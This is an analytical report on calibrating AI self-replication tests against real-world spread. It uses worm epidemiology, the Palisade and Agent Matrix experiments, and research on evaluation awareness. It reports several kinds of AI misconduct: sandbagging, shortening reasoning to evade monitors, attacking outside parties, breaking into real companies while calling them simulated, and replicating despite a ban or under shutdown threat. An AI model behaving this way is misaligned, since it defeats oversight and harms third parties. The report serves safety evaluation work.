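The vulnerable population column is the least reliable. Nobody counted the machines vulnerable to Code Red before the outbreak. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi assume that the number of vulnerable machines equalled the number infected, and they acknowledge that this is a lower bound. For Slammer they use 120,000, although the researchers who monitored the worm saw about 75,000 infected addresses. If the size of the vulnerable population is this uncertain after an outbreak, an estimate for an agent that has never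 spread will be much less certain.

Infected machines are hard to count because internet providers often give a customer's machine a new IP address, so one computer can appear many times. In August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red over two weeks, but no more than about 143,000 at any one time. Tracking a replicating agent by address would run into the same problem.

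Growth stopped for different reasons in the four cases, but never because the worm failed too often against vulnerable machines. Slammer's copies sent so much traffic that they competed with each other for bandwidth. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. WannaCry stopped because one person found a kill switch. The National Audit Office reports that none of the 88 health trusts assessed for security before the attack had passed, yet WannaCry locked devices at only 34 of England's 236 trusts. With the same weak defences, many more trusts might have had devices locked if the kill switch had been found a few days later.

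Mirai is the best case for studying how infections are removed, because it lasted for months. Telefónica Colombia had more infected devices on its network than any other provider, but the number fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues think this suggests the operator acted deliberately. Ten networks held 44% of all infections at one point, so a few companies could greatly shrink the botnet.

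### The growth equation

Researchers usually describe the growth of a worm with an equation borrowed from the study of infectious disease:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected hosts, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate of new infections. N is the total number of vulnerable hosts, infected or not. The contact rate, b, is the average number of vulnerable hosts that one copy reaches per unit of time. Some of those hosts already have the worm, so the equation multiplies by 1 − I/N, the share of vulnerable hosts not yet infected.

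At the start of an outbreak, I/N is close to zero and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b, or about 0.693/b. As I approaches N, copies mostly reach hosts that already have the worm, and growth slows toward zero.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, break the contact rate down further:

b = r × N/2³²

In this formula, r is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses in the system most of the internet used then.

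Code Red shows how this works in practice. Moore, Shannon and Brown compared its growth on 19 July with a curve in which N is 360,000, b is 1.6 per hour, and half of the vulnerable hosts are infected by 16:00. Those values give a doubling time of 0.693/1.6 hours, or 26 minutes, and the following course:

| Time (UTC) | Infected hosts (I) | Share still uninfected (1 − I/N) | New infections per hour |
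|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 121 | 99.97% | 193 |
| 14:00 | 14,100 | 96% | 21,700 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 | 50% | 144,000 |
| 18:00 | 345,900 | 4% | 21,700 |

The curve fits the data well but not exactly. It predicts a peak of 144,000 per hour, or 2,400 per minute, and the researchers measured about 2,000 per minute. *Slammer Worm Dissection* gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, about 40% longer than the 26 minutes the curve implies.

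With b at 1.6 per hour, each copy must have tried about 19,000 addresses an hour, or 5.3 per second. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, slides by the Slammer researchers, puts the rate at about 6 per second.

The number of vulnerable machines, N, sets the maximum number of infections and also affects the speed of an outbreak through b. If only 3,600 machines had been vulnerable to Code Red instead of 360,000, the maximum would have been 100 times lower and the doubling time would have risen from 26 minutes to 43 hours, which is long enough for people to respond. If instead the exploit had failed on two out of every three attempts, the doubling time would have risen only to 78 minutes, and the worm would still have spread across the internet within days. A replication test measures changes in how often the exploit succeeds while holding the number of vulnerable machines fixed.

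The equation describes an average outbreak, and a real one may differ a good deal. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red with identical settings. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable hosts on average, and no more than 80% in 95 of the 100 outbreaks. The outbreaks differed because of chance in the first few infections, which affected all the later spread.

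### The reproduction number

The basic equation leaves out the removal of copies, so it predicts that any worm with a positive contact rate will eventually infect every vulnerable host. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. If R is below one, each generation is smaller than the last on average and the outbreak dies out.

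Sellke and colleagues calculate R for a random-scanning worm by multiplying the number of addresses each copy tries in its lifetime by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. For Code Red, that share was 360,000 in 4.3 billion, or about one in 11,930. A copy therefore had to try about 11,930 addresses, on average, to replace itself. At the speed implied by the fitted curve, this took about 38 minutes. Most copies lasted hours, so R was well above one.

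A small change near this threshold has a large effect. If each copy had scanned at most 10,000 addresses, R would have been 0.84, and Sellke and colleagues calculate a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines in total.

An R above one doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few copies may fail by chance. If R is 1.5 and infections occur independently at random, an outbreak that starts from a single copy has about a 42% chance of dying out. A single trial in which a released agent disappears therefore doesn't show that the agent can't spread.

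R also does not depend directly on speed. Sellke and colleagues found that the total number of attempts decides whether a worm can spread, however slowly it makes them. For an agent,

R = hosts tried before removal × share of those hosts that are suitable × success rate on suitable hosts

Suppose an agent tries one host per hour, succeeds on a third of suitable hosts, and survives for ten days, which Mandiant found to be the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. It tries 240 hosts. If all of them are suitable, as in most replication tests, R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, is 80. If one in ten is suitable, R is 8. If one in 100 is suitable, R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. The agent's success rate in the laboratory would be 33% in all three cases.

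### What a small network can measure

| Quantity | Effect on spread | Can a small test network estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Raises or lowers the contact rate | Yes, for the flaws and defences in the test |
| Time per copy | Limits how quickly each copy produces others | Yes, for the hardware supplied |
| Vulnerable population | Sets the maximum, and often the speed | No; the researchers choose it |
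| Rate of finding targets | Raises or lowers the contact rate | Only within the test network |
| Removal by defenders | Determines how long copies last | No, unless realistic defenders take part |

Even the University of Toronto's test network was small enough to limit its worm's spread. A single copy needs about five doublings to fill the network's 33 hosts, whereas Code Red needed more than 18 to reach 360,000. When the Toronto worm reached its average of 20 hosts, it had infected about 60% of the network, while Code Red at the same size had infected less than 0.01% of its targets.

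Any growth rate from the Toronto experiment is hard to interpret. The number of copies grew from one to about 21 in a week, an average of one doubling every 38 hours. That average combines the early growth with the slowdown as targets ran out, and it would have been different if the researchers had stopped the runs earlier or later.

Calculating R from a completed run is even more misleading. Every copy except the original has exactly one parent, so the average number of new copies made by each copy is just below one, however capable the worm is. The worm produced 20.4 new copies per run, which is 0.95 for each of the 21.4 copies, including the original. Researchers would have to measure R early in a run, while nearly all the targets were still free, but at that stage there are only a few copies to observe.

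Guan and colleagues report that the worm reached up to seven generations, and 5.1 on average, so copies several steps from the original could still replicate. A single break-in could not have shown this. Repeating the experiment 15 times also gives some idea of how much luck matters, and the number of hosts reached varied fairly little between runs.

In a larger network of 3,300 hosts, all with a planted flaw, the researchers could watch exponential growth for much longer. The main problem would remain, because the speed of that growth would still reflect their decision to make every host vulnerable.

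### How far the analogy holds

AI agents are much larger than any of these worms. Slammer fitted in a single 404-byte packet, while the weights that Palisade's agents copied are about 300 million times larger. Sending those weights once at 100 megabits per second takes over two and a half hours, and the number of Code Red infections could double four times in that period. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate one doubling every few days on household devices, which is around a hundred times slower than Code Red.

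Slow growth gives defenders more time. *Internet Quarantine* concluded that a system for containing fast worms would have to react automatically within minutes and block nearly all paths across the internet. All else being equal, a worm that spread 100 times more slowly would allow hours instead of minutes, so people could do some of the work that Slammer spread too fast for them to do.

An agent may not search for targets the way these worms did, though. Code Red and Slammer were easy to detect because they sent so much traffic to random addresses, including unused ones that researchers were watching. The agent in Unit 42's case picked its targets from a list of known installations. An agent like that would seldom contact an unused address, so monitoring those addresses, which produced most of the measurements in this section, might miss it. The formula for b would also be wrong for such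 an agent, because the agent would not send billions of guesses to empty addresses.

The strongest argument that agents could do better than past worms is that they could work out new attacks. N. Guan and colleagues point out that patching a finite set of flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread of worms. Against an agent that can find new attacks, closing one flaw would protect only some of the vulnerable machines.

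Mirai gives some idea of how much an agent could gain by finding new ways to infect devices. In late November 2016, one of the groups running Mirai added an attack on a different kind of router, and the number of infected devices rose to a brief peak of 600,000, at least twice the earlier plateau. People wrote that attack, but an agent might find a new one by itself. Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers soon after the attack, and the total fell again. To sustain such a gain, an agent would have to keep finding new openings at least as fast as defenders closed the old ones.

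Some defences also work against many attacks at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that dividing networks into separate parts, revoking stolen login details and isolating infected hosts would still cut the paths of a widely distributed AI worm, even though the worm might survive the loss of its original operator. WannaCry partly supports this, since the National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected health organisations even where they had not patched Windows.

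In a design where many copies share a few GPUs, the copies might also slow each other down, as Slammer's copies did when they competed for bandwidth.

Hardware is also why the historical values of N do not carry over. Code Red's victims included home computers, and Mirai's were mostly cameras, recorders and routers, many with very little computing power. None of the four worms needed a GPU, so their history does not show how many machines have one.

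## Whether models behave differently in a test

A worm like Code Red behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the internet because its author fixed its instructions in advance. An agent may not, because a language model can detect signs of a test and act differently. Many researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Evaluators therefore also have to consider whether the model will believe the environment is real. A model can still recognise a network with realistic flaws, defences and hardware as a test, or mistake a crude one for a real network.

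### Ability and choice

Whether a test is believable matters little when a capable model is trying its best, because a model that recognises a test server still has to find the flaw, get in and move the weights. Air and colleagues presented their task in seven ways, several of which told the model outright that it was in an isolated test, and Opus 4.6 still had to do the work. Recognising the test might help a little, because a test implies that there is a way in.

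Whether models behave differently in a test matters a great deal when the result depends on what the model chooses to do. A driving examiner can find out whether a candidate is able to park, but not whether the candidate speeds when alone. Refusals, effort and unprompted replication likewise depend more on a model's choices than on its abilities.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, would look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute searched for sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). An automated monitor found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledges that its monitors could have missed some sandbagging.

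Newer models make such searches less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra seems able to sandbag on instruction without alerting monitors designed to catch it. When told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra also sometimes shortened that reasoning, which occasionally let it evade the monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

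Palisade's results show little sign of sandbagging. GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 85 attempts, but it gained full control of the server in 77 of them. A model hiding its abilities would have had little reason to break in first, so difficulty with the copying is a better explanation. This is only indirect evidence, because a model that deliberately held back at the copying stage would produce the same results.

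### Refusals in the Palisade experiment

Refusal rates in Palisade's experiments ranged from 0% to 78%.

| Model and stage | Runs | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second hop | 114 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 421 | 327 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 19% |
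| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 56% |

The first three rows are the most informative because they all concern one model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused most of the time at the first hop, never at the second, and more than three-quarters of the time at the third. Air and colleagues attribute the extra refusals at the third hop to the target application's name, which appeared in the prompt, and built an alternative target with another name. If they are right, the name greatly affected the refusal rate even though it had no bearing on how dangerous the task was.

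They also found that refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the prompt framed the exercise. They report the counts by model and hop, not by framing, so the size of that effect is unclear. The Qwen models often objected to unauthorised access, which suggests that they were refusing to break in rather than to replicate. A model with the same objection might still copy itself onto a machine it had permission to use.

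Excluding refusals can also distort success rates. The 6% success rate at the third hop covers only the 94 of 421 runs in which the model complied. Across all 421 runs, the rate is 1.4%. If some framings made the model both more willing and more successful, the 6% reflects the effect of those framings more than the model's general ability.

### Copying without an instruction

Palisade told its agents to replicate, whereas *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do so without being told. The researchers put each of 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed as one system, and gave the model permission to start more copies of that service.

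In the first scenario, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring the service's response times back to a healthy level. In the second, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither task mentioned replication. Each model had ten trials per scenario, and the researchers counted how often the model made more copies than the task required, which they call overuse. They concluded that over half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under operational pressure.

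| Model | Overuse when overloaded | Overuse when copies were disappearing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most restrained models in the first scenario but had the highest rate in the table in the second. Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who ran only one scenario would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models. The study also supports separating propensity from capability. In the first scenario, both models added copies in every trial, but Qwen2.5-72B made 66 in total and Claude Sonnet 4 made 20.

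The main objection is that the scenarios invite the behaviour. Adding copies is the ordinary way to relieve an overloaded service, and the agents did it with a standard administrative command. In the second scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate installation of itself beyond the reach of the shutdowns, which they call an escape.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they record escape as a behaviour without endorsing it, and judge the risk by whether a model makes more copies than it needs. This test works reasonably well for the overloaded service, where two extra copies were enough and Qwen2.5-72B made between six and seven per trial. It works less well when something keeps deleting copies, because a cautious human administrator might also start several spares. In both scenarios, making too many copies could simply be clumsy administration.

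The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so their copies contained the agent's software but no weights. None of the agents had to break into anything.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a threat of shutdown would make a model break a rule. When they told o4-mini not to use cluster resources, it replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it replicated in three. That difference of one trial could easily be chance, though they describe it as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints. Their table of results shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating under the ban but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials, which contradicts their statement that the Claude models obeyed it completely.

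In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, as it had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. But its RepliBench tasks specify which steps of replication the model should carry out, so the model has little occasion to replicate unasked. The institute searched 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, not for spontaneous replication. Both findings can be correct, because the institute's is reassuring about models that have no particular reason to copy themselves, while Zhang and colleagues studied models for which copying was a good way to do their job.

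*PropensityBench* (2025) has an even broader category, self-proliferation, which includes cloning but also a general tendency to persist, spread and gain influence. A high score in this category would not necessarily mean that a model tends to copy itself.

### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can check whether a model recognizes a test by asking it whether a transcript comes from one, reading the reasoning it writes while working, or examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

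*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did best. Earlier work cited in the paper found scores of up to 0.95 for agents using tools, as they would in a replication test.

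A direct question prompts the model to think about tests, so Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how often it would notice a test unprompted. The answer also depends on the question's wording. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 60% of transcripts from Cybench, the hacking benchmark, as tests when asked one question and at least 95% when asked another.

Reading a model's reasoning has the opposite problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 0.3% of the model's turns contained both stated recognition and internal signs of it, while another 6.5% had only the internal signs. Someone relying on the written reasoning would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. Methods that look for internal signs make mistakes too, but they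 seem to work on many models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used.

The rates in recent system cards vary widely.

| Model | Setting | Evidence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, maximum reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% |
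| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, lower effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same tests, same lower effort | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same replays | Written reasoning | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | Written reasoning | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behavioural tests | Internal activations | About 29% |

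Astra's rate was about five times higher in Apollo's scenarios than in the replays, which started from real conversations and used another model to imitate the tools. The setting therefore matters at least as much as the model. The last row for written reasoning shows that models occasionally mistake real work for a test.

Some model families are recognising tests more often. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic had previously left out the full results of one set of misalignment tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model had recognised all three scenarios as tests and its behaviour could not be trusted to represent what it would do in a real situation.

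### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so these rates do not measure how inaccurate a result is. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments on models' internal activations. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the signals associated with recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

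Evidence from written reasoning is more mixed. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also recognised the test more often, which might have explained its better conduct. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. The tests Astra mentioned don't explain the improvement, though it could still be explained by Astra recognising tests without saying so. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

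Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside parties in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

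After its models broke into real companies while describing them as simulated, Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript, with edits that made the real internet easier to recognise. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So when a model says it is in a simulation, that may be an excuse for continuing rather than the reason it continues. Anthropic's internal research model had originally stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

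Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted harmfully in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In every harmful run, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to the real world, because a model that would stop if the target were real could write the same words as one that would persuade itself that a real target was simulated.

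None of these experiments measured whether an agent would copy its own weights, so their relevance to replication is indirect.

### Which way the results could err

Palisade's success rates among compliant runs are probably the results that test recognition affects least. Any error it causes is more likely to make these rates too low than too high, because a model that can replicate may hide it, while one that can't has no way to fake a working copy. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of compliant runs, so hidden ability could add at most 19 percentage points. A model that scored near zero could be hiding much more. These rates, which exclude refusals, would still be too high as a forecast for a commercial model that often refuses.

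The overuse rates in the Agent Matrix study probably overstate how often models would replicate spontaneously, because the tasks rewarded copying. This would be true even if every model believed the cluster was real. The AI Security Institute's tests found no spontaneous attempts, but they could understate the rate if models recognised the tests and behaved better than they otherwise would, or if the tests gave them no reason to copy themselves.

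It is not known whether models refuse more or less often in tests than in real use. A model might refuse in a test because it suspects researchers want it to, or comply because it believes nothing there is real. In real use, an attacker could also keep rewording a request until the model agreed, while a commercial service might block the request before the model answered. The same uncertainty applies to harmful actions in simulations. Recognizing the test may have raised Astra's rate of 60 in 499 above what it would be on a real network, but it could equally have made some of the other runs look safer than they were.

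## Ways to calibrate tests against the world

Evaluators cannot yet calibrate a whole replication test, because nobody has reported an agent spreading in the wild and so there is no real-world rate of spread to compare a score with. They can still calibrate parts of a test, and published work on hacking, software and biology already contains most of the methods they would need.

### Choosing the flaws

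Researchers could draw a random sample of flaws from a record such as the KEV catalogue, rather than planting whichever flaws are easiest to set up. They could then build a server with each flaw and weight the agent's results by the number of hosts that have it. Weighting can change a score substantially, as these invented numbers show.

| Flaw | Hosts that have it | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
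| A | 90,000 | 20% |
| B | 9,000 | 60% |
| C | 1,000 | 100% |

The unweighted average of the three rates is 60%, but the weighted average is 24% because nine in ten hosts have the flaw the agent handles worst.

The right weights depend on what the test is meant to forecast. Host counts suit forecasts of what an agent would encounter, while Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) scores suit forecasts of which flaws attackers will try.

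Most of the work is in building the servers. CyberGym, a benchmark listed by He and colleagues, already provides 1,507 catalogued flaws in open-source software, but someone would still have to set up a working host for each one. The larger weakness is that catalogues of flaws leave out default passwords and open services. A test drawn only from catalogued flaws would need a separate group of these mistakes, and what testers find on live networks is the best guide to how large that group should be.

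### Mixing in sound machines

An agent outside the laboratory would spend most of its time on machines it cannot break into. PACEbench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes patched machines as distractions, but only a few at a time. If one machine in 1,000 on a real network is vulnerable, a faithful copy of the network needs about 1,000 machines for each vulnerable one.

A cheaper way is to measure the agent separately on vulnerable and sound hosts and calculate the rest. Let d be the share of hosts that are vulnerable, s the success rate on those hosts, v the time the agent spends on a vulnerable host, and w the time it spends on a sound one before giving up. The average time per success is then

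T = (d × v + (1 − d) × w) ÷ (d × s)

As an invented example, suppose that d is 1/1,000, s is one third and v is 45 minutes. For an agent that gives up on a sound host after one minute, T is about 52 hours. For an agent that takes 30 minutes to give up, T is about 63 days. The two agents would have the same score on a server with a planted flaw, but testing them on 50 sound machines would be enough to tell them apart.

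The formula assumes that an agent treats its five-hundredth sound host like its first, but a long run of failures could fill its memory with useless records, or it could learn to recognise hopeless targets sooner. Evaluators could check this by running the agent at two or three densities and comparing the results with the formula. They would still need another source for the real value of d. The closest published figure is from the university penetration test, where professionals found about one flaw per 160 hosts.

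### Changing one feature at a time

Evaluators can measure how much a simplification helps an agent by running the same agent with and without it, on the same budget, and reporting the difference. The main difficulty is the number of runs required. An experiment needs about 80 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 60%. Palisade had 36 runs in which Opus 4.6 complied, enough to show a large improvement over earlier models but not to measure the effect of a modest change to the server.

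Features can also interact. On an unmonitored network, a failed attack on a secure machine only wastes time, but on a monitored one it might raise an alarm. An evaluator who added secure machines and monitoring in separate experiments might see two small drops in performance and miss the large one they cause together. Testing every combination of seven features would take 128 versions of the network, so in practice evaluators would have to choose the pairs most likely to matter.

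METR has tried a rougher method that needs no new runs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) listed 16 features that make real work harder than a benchmark. These include an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes it cannot undo, an opponent who exploits its errors, and no way to check an answer. A task's "messiness" score is the number of these features it has. The tasks they scored averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

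Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a fall in success of roughly 8.1%. It is unclear whether this means percentage points, because the paper defines the underlying measure once as a difference and once as a proportion. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain. Performance improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

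Evaluators could also score replication tests for messiness. The Palisade server would score low on several features, since nothing on it changed unless the agent acted and nobody exploited the agent's mistakes. But evaluators should not use the 8.1% drop per point of messiness to convert a laboratory score into a real-world one. Going from 3 messiness points to 12 would cut success by about 73 percentage points if the linear trend held, and no task in the data was that messy. Kwa and colleagues also chose features that they expected to cause problems for the models of the time, so the relationship may be weaker for later models.

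One experiment shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a complication. Researchers took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the prompt, which differed slightly from the name of the real file, and then guessed. The rise could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred runs in total. The experiment was also meant to test one feature but changed both the prompt and the file names, and the new prompt probably explains most of any improvement.

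### Running the same agents on live networks

The most direct way to check a cyber range is to run the same agents on a real network, with its owner's permission, and see whether the scores agree. Evaluators would keep each agent's model, harness and budget the same in both places, then calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They would also compare the agents' success rates.

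Little research has calibrated tests against the world. He et al. label the environment in each of the 81 papers they review as a CTF, a simulation or a live target, and none of the 19 evaluation benchmarks used a live target. The closest thing to a comparison is the university trial of ARTEMIS, in which two harnesses with nearly equal Cybench scores got very different results on the live network.

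Two harnesses are too few for a correlation. With six agents, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and with 20 agents about 0.45. The agents must also differ in ability, because scores on a range that every agent completes cannot predict anything. Each live run takes hours and needs supervision, and the network's owner has to accept some risk of damage. One network is only one sample, so testing 20 agents at a single well-patched university would reveal little about a hospital. No owner is likely to let an agent install copies of itself, so this method can calibrate tests of the break-in but not of the rest of replication.

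### People as a common yardstick

Human professionals can work on a CTF, a cyber range and a live network, which makes their results a possible link between tests that use different scales. METR's "time horizon" relies on this idea. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on each task and fitted the following curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5, so a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose length equals its horizon. The horizon for o1 was about 39 minutes.

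In replication tests, professionals could work on the same planted flaws and live networks as the agents. At the $60 an hour quoted in the ARTEMIS trial, having ten people spend 20 hours each on The Last Ones would cost $12,000, which is inexpensive by the standards of AI evaluation.

The time a task takes people depends heavily on who they are. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors coding problems that the maintainers of METR's own software had already solved. On three of them, the contractors took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers had. An attacker who already knows a company's network may similarly need far less time than a professional who is new to it. Some of the problems were also hard for models for reasons that human completion times don't capture. Models failed all 30 attempts at the maintainers' easiest problem, which had taken the maintainers under five minutes.

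Human completion times also become a poor measure for very strong models. According to Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The file-name experiment raises a more basic doubt. If a change doubles the time people need but does not hurt the model at all, then the amount a realistic network slows people down cannot be used to estimate how much it would reduce an agent's performance.

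### Forecasts with a score

Evaluators could also write down what they think a test result implies and later check it against what happened. A useful forecast includes an event, a date, a probability and the source that evaluators will use to check the outcome. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

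Forecasting takes little effort, but rare events are a bad test of it. Suppose that one person gives a 1% chance of a replicating agent in the wild next year, another gives 10%, and no such agent appears. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, but a single year without an agent is little evidence about which of them was right. An unnoticed outbreak would also be scored as no outbreak. It would be better to forecast how often a more common event happens, such as the share of planned live-network tests in which an agent gains control of a machine. Zhou and Freeman's forecast that small models would soon match GLM-5.2 is also specific enough to check.

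### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

Most forecasts of this kind depend on somebody's judgement about what a benchmark score means. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, has tried to make that judgement explicit in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked security experts about developing and deploying malware, one step of a cyberattack on a large company. Forecasters had earlier put a criminal group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts saw five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each, estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

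The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest of these tasks. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task.

The experts had split into two discussion groups, whose final estimates for the second-hardest task were 55–60% and 33%. The group with the higher estimate thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other group thought CTF tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems. So most of the uncertainty was about whether the benchmark predicts real work, and a more exact Cybench score would not have reduced it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues call this the "inference gap" and conclude that more CTFs won't narrow it. They recommend tests that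 more closely resemble the real step. Models have since come close to a perfect score on Cybench, so the 40–65% estimate now concerns systems that exist, and researchers could begin to check it.

SaferAI's larger project, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing to espionage. Each model multiplies four quantities:

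annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

The researchers estimate what each quantity would be without AI, using incident data and expert review. They break P(success) into the steps of the attack and multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. Experts then estimate how every quantity would change with a model that can solve a given benchmark task, and give a range for each estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a spread of results.

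This takes a lot of expert time. For one ransomware scenario, each expert made 50 estimates and revised them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine agreed. For the other eight scenarios, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these gaps could make the estimated increase in total risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for locating disagreements. They also found that all four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

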